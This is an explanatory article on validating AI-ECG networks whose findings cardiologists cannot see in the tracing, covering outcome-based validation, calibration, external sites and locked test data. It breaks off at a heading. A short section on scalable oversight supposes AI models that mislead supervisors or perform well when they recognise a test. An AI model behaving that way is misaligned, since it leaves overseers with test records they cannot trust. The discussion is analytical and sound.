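# Validating AI judgments that humans cannot check directly

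## Why some AI judgments cannot be checked by looking

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin, usually for ten seconds. Over the past decade, researchers have trained neural networks on large archives of ECGs, and some of these networks detect conditions that cardiologists cannot find in the same recording. A network that takes an ECG and outputs a diagnosis or a risk is called AI-ECG. Its output can be wrong, but an expert often cannot tell by studying the ECG, so cardiologists have had to find other grounds for believing or rejecting it. People who work on AI safety face the same difficulty on a larger scale, with systems that outperform their supervisors at many tasks.

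In a recorded Mayo Clinic conversation, Francisco Lopez-Jimenez and Zachi Attia, who head the hospital group's cardiology AI programme, describe the typical case. The patients felt fine and their ECGs looked unremarkable to a cardiologist, but the network rated them at high risk of a weak heart pump. Suppose the cardiologist spends an hour re-examining one of these ECGs and asks two colleagues to look at it, and all three see a normal tracing. This tells them almost nothing about whether the network is right, because a tracing can look normal whether the heart is weak or strong.

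The appearance of an ECG can even be misleading. *Application of Artificial Intelligence to the ECG* (Noseworthy, 2024) describes a 25-year-old woman with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease that thickens the heart muscle. The network estimated a 72.6% probability that she had the disease. After surgeons removed part of the thickened muscle, her ECG looked more abnormal, but the network's estimate fell to 2.5%. Among people in the network's test data whose ECGs counted as normal, it flagged 25 of the 27 who had the disease and wrongly flagged 56 of the 417 who did not.

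In some well-publicised AI catches, the ECG was visibly abnormal. In February 2025 an emergency department in New York sent a 45-year-old man home with asthma treatment. His abnormal ECG was flagged by EchoNext, an AI-ECG that doctors in NewYork-Presbyterian's *AI Model EchoNext Receives FDA Clearance to Aid Early Detection* describe as a triage tool. An ultrasound scan a week later found his heart pumping out just 10% of its blood at each beat. In Advisory Board's *A routine ED visit, a life-saving AI catch* (2026), Roxana Mehran, president of the American College of Cardiology, says that a cardiologist in an office would have ordered the scan, but that a busy emergency department easily overlooks it. Pierre Elias, who led EchoNext's development, says in The New York Times' *Doctors thought it was asthma. AI flagged a serious heart problem* (2026) that many ECGs are abnormal, and that scanning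 everyone who has one would probably bankrupt health care. Still, a second look at this man's ECG would at least have confirmed that something might be wrong, whereas a second look at the Mayo patients' ECGs would not have.

### What the network learns from

The left ventricle pumps blood to the body, and the ejection fraction is the share of its blood that it pushes out with each beat. Even a healthy ventricle does not empty completely. *An Artificial Intelligence Analysis of Electrocardiograms for the Clinical Diagnosis* treats values above 50% as preserved and values below 40% as reduced. Doctors normally measure the ejection fraction with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound examination that shows the chambers and valves in motion. The echocardiogram is the reference test for the heart's pumping, the independent measurement that cardiologists accept as the right answer. It is expensive and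 not always easy to perform, so doctors order it when they have a reason, but a failing heart may cause no symptoms for years. Up to 6% of people may have an ejection fraction below 50% without symptoms, according to Siontis, Noseworthy and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography in cardiovascular disease management*.

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. It often comes and goes, so a ten-second ECG shows it only if it is present during the recording. Researchers have trained neural networks to estimate, from an ECG with a normal rhythm, whether the patient has atrial fibrillation at other times.

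Attia, Harmon and colleagues explain the training in *Application of Artificial Intelligence to the Electrocardiogram*. A standard ECG has twelve leads, each giving a different view of the same electrical activity. Sampling each lead 500 times a second for ten seconds gives 5,000 × 12 = 60,000 numbers, which are the network's only input. Researchers collect many such recordings from patients who also had an echocardiogram, and label each recording with the ejection fraction. The network computes a single number between 0 and 1 from each recording. An optimisation procedure compares that number with the label and adjusts each of the network's internal parameters, called weights, to reduce the error. It repeats this over the whole collection until the error stops falling. The researchers then fix the weights, after which the network is a deterministic formula that always gives the same number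 for the same recording.

The superhuman ability comes from the labels. Nobody has to know what a weak heart looks like on an ECG, because the label comes from an ultrasound and training picks up whatever in the tracing goes with it. Siontis and colleagues describe a different kind of network, which sorts ECGs into 21 heart rhythms and whose labels came from a committee of cardiologists. It matched the committee exactly on 80% of 828 test recordings, significantly better than a single cardiologist did. Anyone who disputes one of its outputs can ask the committee to look at the ECG, but no committee of ECG readers could check an estimate of ejection fraction that way.

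According to Attia and colleagues, cardiologists cannot simply learn to see what the network picks up because clinicians learn named features of the tracing, such as a raised segment that indicates a heart attack, and a disease has to change the signal a good deal before it alters one of those features. A network can combine many small variations across leads and time points. This explanation is plausible, but it describes the kind of pattern involved without identifying the pattern itself. Elias told Physics World, in *Deep-learning model outperforms cardiologists in identifying hidden heart disease* (2025), that after reading more than 10,000 ECGs he still cannot see what the EchoNext model picks up. The model found more heart disease than the cardiologists in a direct comparison.

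When people cannot see what a network detects, they also cannot see its mistakes. Attia and colleagues report an experiment in which Xintian Han's team made almost invisible changes to ECGs that caused an accurate detector of atrial fibrillation to misclassify normal rhythm with high certainty. A cardiologist would catch that error, since atrial fibrillation is visible on an ECG while it is happening. If someone altered a recording in the same way to fool a network that estimates ejection fraction, a cardiologist could not tell from the ECG that the estimate was wrong.

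### Checking one output and validating a source

Sending the patient for an echocardiogram checks a single output. To validate the network itself, researchers take many of its outputs, obtain the true answer for each, and count how often the network was right. If it was right often enough, doctors rely on the next output without checking it. This is called outcome-based validation when the outputs are judged against later measurements or events, rather than by the network's reasoning or how convincing an output looks.

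Hospitals check some AI-ECG outputs with a scan and not others. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* (Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-ECG as a way to select patients for confirmatory testing, so a positive output leads to a scan that checks it. A negative output may lead to no further testing. Lopez-Jimenez and Attia count it as a benefit that clinicians stopped sending some patients for echocardiograms that would have come out normal. When a patient gets no scan, the decision depends entirely on how accurate the network has been for other people. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* (Sau and Ng, 2023) suggests that doctors might someday act on some positive outputs without confirmation too, by prescribing blood thinners based only on a very high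 predicted risk of atrial fibrillation, but says this would need supporting trials first.

Some properties of a network cannot be checked in a single case. Noseworthy describes a 35-year-old man to whom the network gave a 76% probability of a low ejection fraction. An echocardiogram measured his ejection fraction at 18%, which confirmed that the network was right to flag him but not that 76% was the right probability. The same result would be consistent with a probability of 40% or 99%. Checking the figure requires many patients with outputs near 76%, to see whether about 76% of them have a low ejection fraction.

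Source validation can fail when the next case differs from the ones on record. Attia and colleagues note that a network will produce a number for any input, including inputs unlike its training data. A good record with adults at one hospital does not by itself show that the network is reliable for children, or for a recording on which a nurse has swapped two electrodes.

Doctors have long placed this kind of trust in treatments. Sau and Ng observe that several are used extensively because trials favoured them, although nobody clearly understands how they work. They still favour some degree of explainability in AI, but don't require a complete understanding of the model.

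### Scoring a source

Measuring how often a network is right takes several numbers, as a hypothetical screening programme shows. Suppose 10,000 people have an ECG and 200 of them (2%) have a weak heart. The test's *sensitivity* is the share of ill people it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of healthy people it does not flag. Suppose both are 86%, which is realistic. In *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram* (2019), Mayo researchers published a network for detecting ejection fractions of 35% or less. *Precision Medicine for Electrocardiogram Interpretation* gives its sensitivity as 86.3% and its specificity as 85.7%.

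| | Weak heart | Healthy heart | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 172 | 1,372 | 1,544 |
| Not flagged | 28 | 8,428 | 8,456 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The network finds 172 of the 200 ill people (86%). It also flags 14% of the 9,800 healthy ones, which makes 1,372 false alarms. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who truly have the condition, here 172 / 1,544, or about 11%. Eight out of nine alarms are false, although the network is right about 86% of the ill and 86% of the healthy. In general, with prevalence standing for the share of people who are ill,

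positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

In this formula, the positive predictive value depends mostly on prevalence. *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm* studied 13,960 patients from four American sites and found a sensitivity of 84.5% and a specificity of 83.6%, both slightly worse than in the invented programme. Yet the positive predictive value was 30.5%, because 7.9% of the patients had a low ejection fraction. All the patients in the study had undergone an echocardiogram as part of ordinary care, so they were probably sicker than the general public. At a prevalence of 2%, a network with 86% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 98.2% to reach a positive predictive value of even 50%.

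A network with an 11% hit rate can still be useful. A flagged person in the example is more than five times as likely to be ill as a random member of the group, and a false alarm leads only to an ultrasound scan. If a flag led to surgery, the same network would be useless. Accuracy, the share of all outputs that are correct, measures neither how much a flag raises the likelihood of illness nor what happens after a false alarm. The network's accuracy is 86%, while a test that never flagged anyone would score 98%.

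The network outputs a number between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which it starts flagging people. Sensitivity and specificity depend on that threshold. A lower one catches more ill people but raises more false alarms. The *AUC* (area under the curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen ill person a higher number than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The Mayo network's AUC was 0.93.

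AUC depends only on the order in which the network ranks people, so halving every output would leave it unchanged. But halving them would ruin the *calibration*, which is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a network is well calibrated, about 76 of every 100 patients with an output of 76% turn out to have the condition. A good ranking is enough for a doctor who is only deciding whom to scan first, but a doctor weighing a patient's risk against a drug's side effects needs the predicted risk to be accurate.

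### Where the true answer comes from

All these measures work only if someone can find out the truth, and how they can do so depends on what the output is about.

A low ejection fraction is a **hidden present fact**. The ECG reader cannot see it, but another instrument can measure it the same day, with errors of its own. *Diagnosis and treatment of new heart failure with reduced ejection fraction* (Harmon, Witt and colleagues, 2021) describes a 41-year-old man whose ECG showed human readers only nonspecific abnormalities. The network gave a probability of about 98% that his ejection fraction was low. An echocardiogram measured it at 41% and a magnetic resonance scan at 34%. With a cutoff of 35%, the network's output would be a false alarm according to the echocardiogram and a hit according to the magnetic resonance scan.

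Whether a patient has intermittent atrial fibrillation is also a fact about the present, but it is harder to check. A portable monitor can confirm the condition by recording an episode, but a month of monitoring that records nothing can only show that the patient probably doesn't have it, because the next episode may have come later. Some of the alarms counted as false in any study of these networks may therefore be correct.

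No instrument can check a prediction about a **future event** when it is made, but researchers can check it once enough time has passed. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Role in Diagnosing Heart Failure* describes a network that predicted death within a year with an AUC of 0.85 among 45,285 patients whose ECGs doctors had judged normal. Researchers can test such a network on old recordings, for which the year has already passed. Death is a *hard outcome*, an event that matters in itself and is difficult to misjudge; stroke is another. Because hard outcomes can take years to accumulate, researchers often count a *surrogate outcome*, a measure that stands in for a hard one, such as the number of new diagnoses. But a tool may produce many new diagnoses without preventing any deaths, if treatment comes too late to help or if the newly diagnosed patients would have done well anyway.

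Other **claims cannot be settled by any observation**. Networks can estimate a person's age from an ECG, and a birth certificate shows how far off the estimate is. But Harmon and colleagues also call this number a "physiologic" age, which suggests that a 40-year-old with an ECG age of 55 has a heart that is in some sense 55, and no instrument measures that. Researchers can usefully test whether people with a high ECG age die sooner, but that tests a forecast rather than the original claim. A statement such as "this patient would have lived if her doctors had treated her in March" is even harder to check, because nobody can observe what would have happened if they had. A randomised trial can estimate the treatment's average effect across many patients, but not what it would have done for her.

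### The wider problem of oversight

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task requires. Developers steer large models by supervising them with labels, reward signals or critiques. This works as long as the supervisors can tell a good answer from a bad one. When a model has important knowledge that they lack, their ratings may reward answers that only look right, and they have no straightforward way to be certain that any particular decision of theirs is correct. Researchers have proposed methods that use AI systems to help people judge answers, and have tested some of them on questions with known answers.

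AI-ECG is a useful example because cardiologists cannot judge its answer about a hidden weak heart themselves, but they can often find out whether it was right from an ultrasound scan or a few years of death records. These two abilities usually go together. Because they are separate here, there is evidence on what happens when people evaluate a system that outperforms them at a task in ways they don't understand, including where the evaluation went wrong.

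An ECG network is still an easy case because it does a single task, and researchers can collect a very large number of examples with known answers. NewYork-Presbyterian's doctors trained EchoNext on more than 700,000 pairs of ECGs and echocardiograms. A general AI system may both write software and assess chemical processes, and its record on software is weak evidence of how well it assesses chemistry. The weights of the ECG networks discussed here also stay fixed after training, so an error rate that researchers measured last year still describes the same network this year, even if the patients have changed. Developers often replace general systems, and the old system's record may not fully apply to the new one.

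Finally, an ECG network pursues no goals. Its output depends on 60,000 numbers and a set of fixed weights, so it cannot detect that researchers are testing it and behave differently when they stop. Bowman and colleagues include models that try to mislead their human supervisors in the oversight problem. A model that could recognise a test could perform well on purpose, which would make its record much weaker evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time.

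## Comparing old predictions with a second measurement

The cheapest way to validate an AI-ECG is to run it on old ECGs from patients who also had an echocardiogram, then compare its outputs with the ejection fractions measured at the time. Hospitals already hold such records for many people, so researchers need no new patients. The best-known example is the validation of the Mayo Clinic network for low ejection fraction, published in 2019.

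The two tests have to be close together in time, because an ejection fraction can fall after a heart attack or recover with treatment. The acceptable gap is a judgment call. *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm* accepted pairs up to 30 days apart, although half of its patients had both tests within about a day. *Artificial intelligence-based identification of left ventricular systolic dysfunction from 12-lead electrocardiograms* (König, Hohenstein and colleagues, 2023) tested another group's model at the Heart Center Leipzig and allowed seven days. Requiring both tests excludes most of an archive. The Leipzig team had 216,875 ECGs but could score the model on only 42,291.

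Researchers then divide the patients into three sets, usually in the way Sau and Ng describe. The network learns from a training set, developers use a validation set to choose between versions, and nobody uses the test set until the end. Only the test set gives a fair score, because a network can score well on recordings it has already seen by fitting their quirks. No patient should appear in more than one set, or the network might recognise the patient instead of the disease.

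The Mayo researchers built their network with data from 44,959 patients and tested it on another 52,870. The network flagged every patient whose output was at least 0.256, including some it gave only a 30% probability of a weak heart. The sensitivity and specificity of about 86% mentioned earlier come from these test patients. About 7.8% of them had an ejection fraction of 35% or less, so the positive predictive value was about 34%, meaning that roughly two out of three flagged patients had an ejection fraction above 35% on the echocardiogram.

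### False alarms that came true

Some patients developed a weak heart after the AI had flagged them and an echocardiogram had shown no problem. *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram* compared these patients with unflagged patients whose echocardiograms had also shown no weak heart. The flagged group later developed one at about four times the rate (hazard ratio 4.1, 95% confidence interval 3.3 to 5.0).

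One explanation is that the network correctly detected disease before the echocardiogram could. Disease may disturb the heart's electrical activity before it damages enough muscle to lower the ejection fraction. An ultrasound measurement of pumping would then still be normal after the ECG had changed. Bollmann and colleagues take the Mayo result as support for this hypothesis.

The pattern also appears with other models. In Leipzig, 4.2% of the patients who had a normal ejection fraction and a later scan developed a weak heart, and the risk was again about four times higher among those with a high model output. *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled ECG Screening for LVSD in LBBB* studied patients with left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical wiring. Of the patients the model had falsely flagged, 38% later developed a weak heart, compared with 8.5% of those it had correctly not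 flagged.

But the network may instead have detected a risk factor, such as high blood pressure or an old heart attack, that can change an ECG and also weaken the heart years later. If so, the ejection fraction was normal on the day of the scan and the alarm really was false. *Artificial intelligence analysis of the single-lead ECG predicts long-term clinical outcomes* gives some reason to take this explanation seriously. Among patients with a normal echocardiogram, 27.2% of those flagged had a major cardiovascular event within two years, against 11.9% of the others. These events include much more than a weakening heart, so the model may have been detecting poor cardiovascular health in general.

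Which explanation is right matters for judging the network, because its output is supposed to indicate the patient's current ejection fraction, but it hardly matters to a doctor deciding whom to scan again next year. König and colleagues could rule out that the flagged patients had merely started closer to the cut-off, because the model's output still predicted later weakness after they adjusted for age, sex and the first ejection fraction. They did not adjust for blood pressure or earlier heart attacks.

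A late reference test is also easy to abuse. Suppose a developer counts a false alarm as an early success if the patient's heart later weakens, and otherwise says that the disease has not shown up yet. No false alarm could then count against the network. To avoid this, researchers have to score the forecast as a separate claim, with its own deadline and errors, and leave the original score unchanged.

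In the Leipzig study, the model's AUC was 0.88 for detecting a weak heart at the time of the ECG, but only 0.68 for predicting one in patients whose ejection fraction was still normal. Half of the follow-up scans took place within 343 days. Only 9% of the patients flagged for future weakness had developed it by their later scan, so more than nine in ten alarms still looked false despite the fourfold risk. The model also missed 42% of the patients who developed it. Some of the flagged patients may have become ill after their later scan, but the study rightly doesn't count them as correct predictions.

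These percentages may also be unrepresentative, because nobody planned the follow-up scans in advance and the patients who had one probably had a medical reason to come back. The model's flags did not cause the scans, since the researchers ran it on the ECGs retrospectively. Rescanning flagged and unflagged people on the same schedule would give better evidence that the echocardiogram was late to show the problem, if the gap persisted between people with similar known risks. For this reason, König and colleagues ask for a prospective study with planned scans.

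### Testing the network at other hospitals

All the patients in the 2019 study came from Mayo, including those in the test set. Testing on held-out patients shows whether a network has overfitted the recordings it trained on, but not whether it depends on one hospital's ECG machines, ultrasound practices or mix of patients. External validation tests a finished model on data from places that were not involved in building it.

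The 2026 validation of Mayo's network followed a strict version of this method. The network tested was a successor to the 2019 version, rebuilt in different software and trained to detect an ejection fraction of 40% or less, in line with current treatment guidelines. Hospitals in Boston, New York, Rapid City and Salt Lake City supplied the records of 16,000 patients. The researchers fixed the network and its threshold before seeing the data. They also required the 95% confidence intervals for sensitivity and specificity to lie entirely above 80%. The network met this requirement, with lower limits of 82.2% and 82.9%, and both measures exceeded 80% at each of the four sites.

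That result leaves out 2,040 of the 16,000 records because the software rejected their ECGs. It rejected 1,719 of them because of a filter setting on the ECG machine. When the researchers calculated a worst case by counting every rejected ECG as a wrong answer, sensitivity fell to 76.5% and specificity to 72.7%, both below the pass mark. This is a harsh test, since a rejected ECG produces no result that could mislead anyone. Still, a hospital whose machines use that setting would get little use from the network. The study also excluded patients with pacemaker-driven rhythms, so it provides no evidence about them.

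The network was more useful for ruling out a weak heart than for diagnosing one. It returned a negative result for 78% of the patients, or about 10,900 people, of whom about 170 had a low ejection fraction. The *negative predictive value*, the share of unflagged people who don't have the condition, was therefore 98.4%. A test that cleared everybody would have scored 92.1%, so this is less impressive than it sounds. But a negative result did lower the chance that a patient had a weak heart from 7.9% to 1.6%, which may be low enough to postpone a scan if nothing else suggests heart disease. A positive result raised the chance to only 30.5%, which is far too low for a diagnosis but a good reason to do the scan. Relying on negative results would have missed the 170 patients, who made up about 15% of everyone with a weak heart.

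Some false alarms were more wrong than others. Of about 2,110, roughly 470 were in patients with an ejection fraction between 40% and 50%. The network flagged about half of patients in that range, compared with 92.3% of those at 30% or below and 13.7% of those at 50% or above. Some of the false alarms near the cut-off may reflect ultrasound measurement errors, since the study relied on each hospital's routine readings without a second reader. Such errors cannot explain most of the false alarms, though, because 1,638 were in patients whose measured ejection fraction was at least 50%.

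Researchers who test a model on external data may still have a financial interest in it. Anumana, which develops the software, funded the study, and several of its employees were among the authors. Mayo analysed the data without the company's participation, but Mayo and some of its researchers may also profit from the product. Outside teams often cannot run such a test. Bollmann and colleagues cite a comparison of published AI-ECG models for detecting a weak heart, in which the researchers could obtain only 4 of 51 models. Even the Leipzig team, which had access to a model, had to work out its own threshold because the developers had not published theirs.

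Despite these obstacles, the basic finding has held up well. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application*, list teams in several countries that built similar networks with AUCs above 0.9, so the signal is unlikely to be peculiar to Mayo's archive. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases* pooled five external validations covering 101,875 patients and found a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 79%.

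### People whom nobody sent for a scan

Almost everyone in these archives had an echocardiogram because a doctor wanted one. People with a weak heart but no symptoms are the main target of a screening programme, yet they are the least likely to be in the archives. This selective testing can distort a network's apparent accuracy, and adding more records of the same sort would not fix the problem.

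A study that scans people regardless of medical need can fill the gap. In *External validation of a deep learning electrocardiogram algorithm to detect ventricular dysfunction*, Attia, Tseng and colleagues (2021) ran the original Mayo network on 4,277 adults from a population study in two Russian cities. Only 26 of them had an ejection fraction of 35% or less. With the threshold from the 2019 study, the network found 7 of the 26. Lowering the threshold from 0.256 to 0.0163 raised this to 22, but the network then flagged 36% of all participants, and only 1.4% of those had an ejection fraction that low.

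The estimates are rough because there were only 26 cases, and it is unclear why the network did so much worse. The ECG machines and the ultrasound measurements differed from Mayo's, and the participants were younger and healthier. The reference test was also unreliable, since two standard ways of calculating the ejection fraction agreed poorly, with one accounting for only 30% of the variation in the other. The researchers used the one that cardiologists generally consider more accurate.

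A different model did far better in Seoul. Rhee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence–Driven Electrocardiogram Screening for Asymptomatic Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, tested it on 40,713 people who had chosen a health check that included an echocardiogram. It flagged 29 of the 32 cases of a weak heart and raised 348 false alarms in more than 60,000 pairs of tests. Because these people chose the check, they were not a random sample of the public either, but no doctor had selected them for suspected heart disease.

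| Where the test took place | Weak heart means | Share with a weak heart | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mayo test set | 35% or less | 7.8% | 0.93 | 86.3% | 85.7% | about 34% |
| Four American sites | 40% or less | 7.9% | 0.92 | 84.5% | 83.6% | 30.5% |
| Leipzig (another model) | below 40% | 14.9% | 0.88 | 82% | 77% | 40% |
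| Two Russian cities | 35% or less | 0.6% | 0.82 | 26.9% | 97.4% | 5.9% |
| Seoul (another model) | 40% or less | 0.05% | 0.97 | 90.6% | 99.4% | 7.7% |

The low positive predictive values in Russia and Seoul are unsurprising, because weak hearts are rare there. The sensitivities are harder to predict. No one could have predicted from the results at Mayo or the four American sites that the same threshold would miss 19 of 26 cases in Russia. A threshold can also miss many cases when the model still ranks patients well. In *Validating ECG-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Cardiomyopathy Detection in Obstetric Patients*, one model had an AUC of 0.865 but a sensitivity of only 46.1%. A hospital that wants to screen a new group therefore needs some scans from that group, including scans of people the network has not flagged.

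Old pairs of tests also cannot show that a network benefits anyone. The researchers computed its outputs long after the doctors had made their decisions, so no output changed a patient's treatment. Some correct alarms would have given doctors no new information, since 24.3% of the patients in the four-site study already had a history of heart failure. Any benefit also depends on whether doctors act on the alarms, so to measure it, researchers have to give the outputs to some clinicians and not to others, as in the EAGLE trial, reported in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021).

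## Comparing old predictions with recorded deaths

Countries with good records register every death, whereas people get an echocardiogram only if somebody orders one. Researchers who check a network's predictions against recorded deaths can therefore include everyone who had an ECG, even people whom no doctor suspected of heart disease. This avoids much of the selective testing that weakens the studies of ejection fraction. Researchers can also test a forecast that no instrument could have confirmed on the day of the ECG.

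Obermeyer, Schubert, Ross, Mullainathan and Lingman published a study of this kind in *Nature* in June 2026. Their network estimates a person's risk of sudden cardiac death, which kills up to 300,000 Americans a year. Dockrill (2026), in *Scientists Discover a Hidden Heart Signal That Can Predict Sudden Cardiac Death*, describes it as a sudden, unexpected death within an hour from a heart-related cause. The immediate cause is often ventricular fibrillation or ventricular tachycardia, rhythms in which the heart's lower chambers quiver or race and may pump too little blood. An implanted defibrillator can detect such a rhythm and stop it with an electric shock, but someone has to know in advance that the patient needs one.

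Doctors decide who gets a defibrillator mainly by ejection fraction, which is a poor guide. Obermeyer (2025), in *Lowering the Cost of Healthcare*, told a committee of the US Congress that two-thirds of defibrillators never fire, although each can cost up to $50,000 and requires risky surgery. Yet hundreds of thousands of people die every year without one because no doctor suspected their risk. A better forecast could reduce both unneeded implants and deaths among people whose risk goes unnoticed.

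### Learning from death certificates

The researchers linked 441,614 ECGs from Halland, a region of Sweden, to national death certificates. The ECGs came from roughly 180,000 patients, according to Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*.

A missing death certificate does not prove that a patient survived the year. The team's certificates ended in December 2016, so someone who had an ECG that June could have died the following spring without the researchers knowing. According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, which contains the referees' comments and the team's replies, the researchers therefore searched the region's health records, which continued until 2022. A visit more than a year after the ECG showed that the patient had survived the year. The researchers excluded ECGs, about 5% of the total, when they could not determine this way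 whether the patient had survived. That percentage, like every figure in the file, comes from an earlier version of the study, and the published figures differ somewhat.

The network is a 64-layer version of ResNet, a standard design. Obermeyer was interested in the data, and told Scientific American that there was "nothing interesting about" the network. The main difficulty was that sudden death is rare. In the earlier version, it followed only about 1 in 200 ECGs within a year, so the network had few examples to learn from.

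The hosts of the medical podcast Code & Cure explain in *How Deep Learning Finds Hidden Clues In A Standard EKG* that the researchers trained the network on three related tasks at once. It had to predict sudden death among all patients, sudden death among only those who died within a year, and a reduced ejection fraction among those who had an echocardiogram. The second task is a clever addition because the network cannot solve it just by recognising that somebody is very ill. Everyone in that group died, so the network has to find what separates the sudden deaths from the rest.

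### Locking data away until the network was final

A test set loses its value if researchers keep looking at it. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a network, scores them all on the test set and publishes the best one. Part of that version's lead will be luck, even if it never trained on any test recordings. The same thing happens less visibly when a team changes the threshold or the age limit after seeing a disappointing score.

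Obermeyer's team divided the Swedish data to prevent this. They trained the network on 30% of the data, used another 30% to produce every result in the version they submitted to the journal, and left the other 40% untouched. In a cover letter written after the first round of reviews, they proposed to retrain the network on the 60% they had already used, without changing the method, and then freeze it before calculating the main results on the remaining 40%. They told the editor that they would understand if the journal reconsidered the paper because of those results.

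The predictions held up when compared with recorded deaths. Patient Care Online's *Artificial Intelligence ECG Model Identifies Patients at Higher Risk* (2026) reports the figures, which come from 119,541 locked ECGs of 35,885 patients under 80.

| | Earlier version | Published, on locked data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUC for sudden death within a year | 0.837 | 0.872 |
| Share flagged as high risk | 1.8% | 2.2% |
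| Sudden deaths per year among the flagged | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| Sudden deaths per year among those with a reduced ejection fraction | 4.4% | 4.6% |

The final network had about twice as much training data, which may explain the improvement. The extra data could also have hidden some overfitting in the earlier figures, but it could not have inflated the new ones.

This safeguard depends on trust, because the team held the locked data and outsiders cannot check that nobody looked at it. The locked patients also came from the same Swedish region as the others, so testing on them could not show whether the network works elsewhere. The number of ECGs makes the evidence look larger than it is, because many patients had several recordings. Among the 29,462 patients behind the earlier results, only 112 died suddenly.

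### What a flag means

About 93 of every 100 people the published network flagged did not die suddenly within the year. A flag meant only that a patient was at elevated risk, so surviving a 7% risk does not show that the flag was wrong. In a test for a weak heart, by contrast, every flagged patient without the condition would be a false alarm. Calibration therefore matters more here than it did for ejection fraction.

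The first submission contained no calibration results, so the researchers added them at a referee's request. They sorted the Swedish ECGs by predicted risk into ten groups of equal size and compared the average prediction in each group with the share of patients who died suddenly. A plot of these numbers against each other is called a calibration curve, and it follows the diagonal if the predictions are right. The average gap was 0.1 percentage points, which is a good result, although the average risk was only about 0.5%. The top group also mixes the 1.8% of ECGs that the network flagged with a much larger number that it did not, so the comparison is coarse at the high predicted risks where a doctor would use it.

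The researchers also reported a Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with a sudden death counted as 1 and anything else as 0. The network scored 0.005, where lower is better, but giving every patient the average risk of 0.52% would also score about 0.005 (0.0052 × 0.9948). The score is nearly useless for such a rare event, and the researchers warned that it is hard to interpret.

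Calibration was worse among patients who had undergone an echocardiogram. They died suddenly more often than the network predicted, probably because their doctors had ordered the scan for reasons that the ECG does not show.

Ejection fraction also adds information to the network's estimate. In the earlier version, 11.6% of patients with a flagged ECG and an ejection fraction of 35% or less died suddenly within a year. For patients with an equally low ejection fraction but no flag, the rate works out to about 3%. If that difference holds up, the network might help doctors decide which patients with a weak heart can do without a defibrillator, as well as find new candidates for one.

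The most widely repeated result is that ejection fraction missed 86.1% of the patients whom the network flagged. This is true but easy to misread, because in the earlier version more than three-quarters of the ECGs belonged to patients with no ejection fraction on record. Nobody had performed the ultrasound on these patients, so it could not have given a wrong answer. Patients whose ejection fraction was measured and normal allow a fairer comparison. Among them, the network found a group with a sudden-death rate of 6.4% a year, compared with 4.6% among patients with a reduced ejection fraction, according to Patient Care Online. So the network does detect a risk that the ultrasound cannot.

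Both methods still miss most sudden deaths. In the earlier version, the network flagged 20.4% of the ECGs that preceded a sudden death, while a reduced ejection fraction identified 18.1%.

### Three countries and three definitions

The researchers also tested the network on patients from a health system in California and a hospital in Taiwan, without retraining it on either. They could not use the same outcome in each place.

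| | Sweden | United States | Taiwan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome | Sudden cardiac death on a death certificate | Dangerous rhythm in the health records | Cardiac arrest with an investigated cause |
| ECGs | 119,541 | 251,858 | 4,107 |
| Published AUC | 0.872 | 0.822 | 0.767 |

One referee called these validations "forced" and suggested moving some to the supplement or dropping them. The American test did not count sudden deaths. The Taiwanese patients did not resemble the Swedish population, because they had come to an emergency department and the dataset combined people who later had a cardiac arrest with selected controls.

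The researchers kept the tests in the main text and argued that the mismatch was partly an advantage, because every definition of sudden cardiac death has flaws. Obermeyer and Gossen acknowledge in *The reinvention of medicine with AI* that death certificates include some sudden deaths that no arrhythmia caused. Health records contain a dangerous rhythm only if someone was monitoring the heart when it occurred. Investigating each case identifies the cause more reliably, but the Taiwanese dataset contained only 96 cases of later cardiac arrest.

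If the network had merely learned the habits of Swedish doctors who fill in death certificates, we would not expect it to predict heart rhythms in California. Success on three outcomes with different flaws is therefore better evidence than success on three sets of Swedish certificates, but it is weaker if the flaws have a common cause. For instance, very ill people are more likely to die suddenly, and hospitals monitor them more closely, so a network that detected only general illness might do well on both outcomes.

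The referee also found it odd that the network predicted dangerous rhythms better in the United States than in Sweden, where it was trained. In the earlier version, the AUC was 0.792 in the United States and 0.743 in Sweden. The researchers offered two explanations. Americans' predicted risks varied much more, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points against 0.9 in Sweden, and people are easier to rank when their risks differ a lot. Sweden also probably under-records dangerous rhythms, whereas American hospitals receive higher payments when they document one. If nobody records a Swedish patient's episode, a correct prediction counts as a false alarm.

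The difference in predicted risks is clear in the data, but the under-recording is harder to establish. The team tried to measure how often Swedish doctors monitor heart rhythms and found only a few patients with portable monitors in the records. Either monitoring was very rare or it was missing from the records. The American figures may instead be too high, because the AUC rises if hospitals look hardest for dangerous rhythms in the patients who already seem most at risk.

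#### Using the same threshold everywhere

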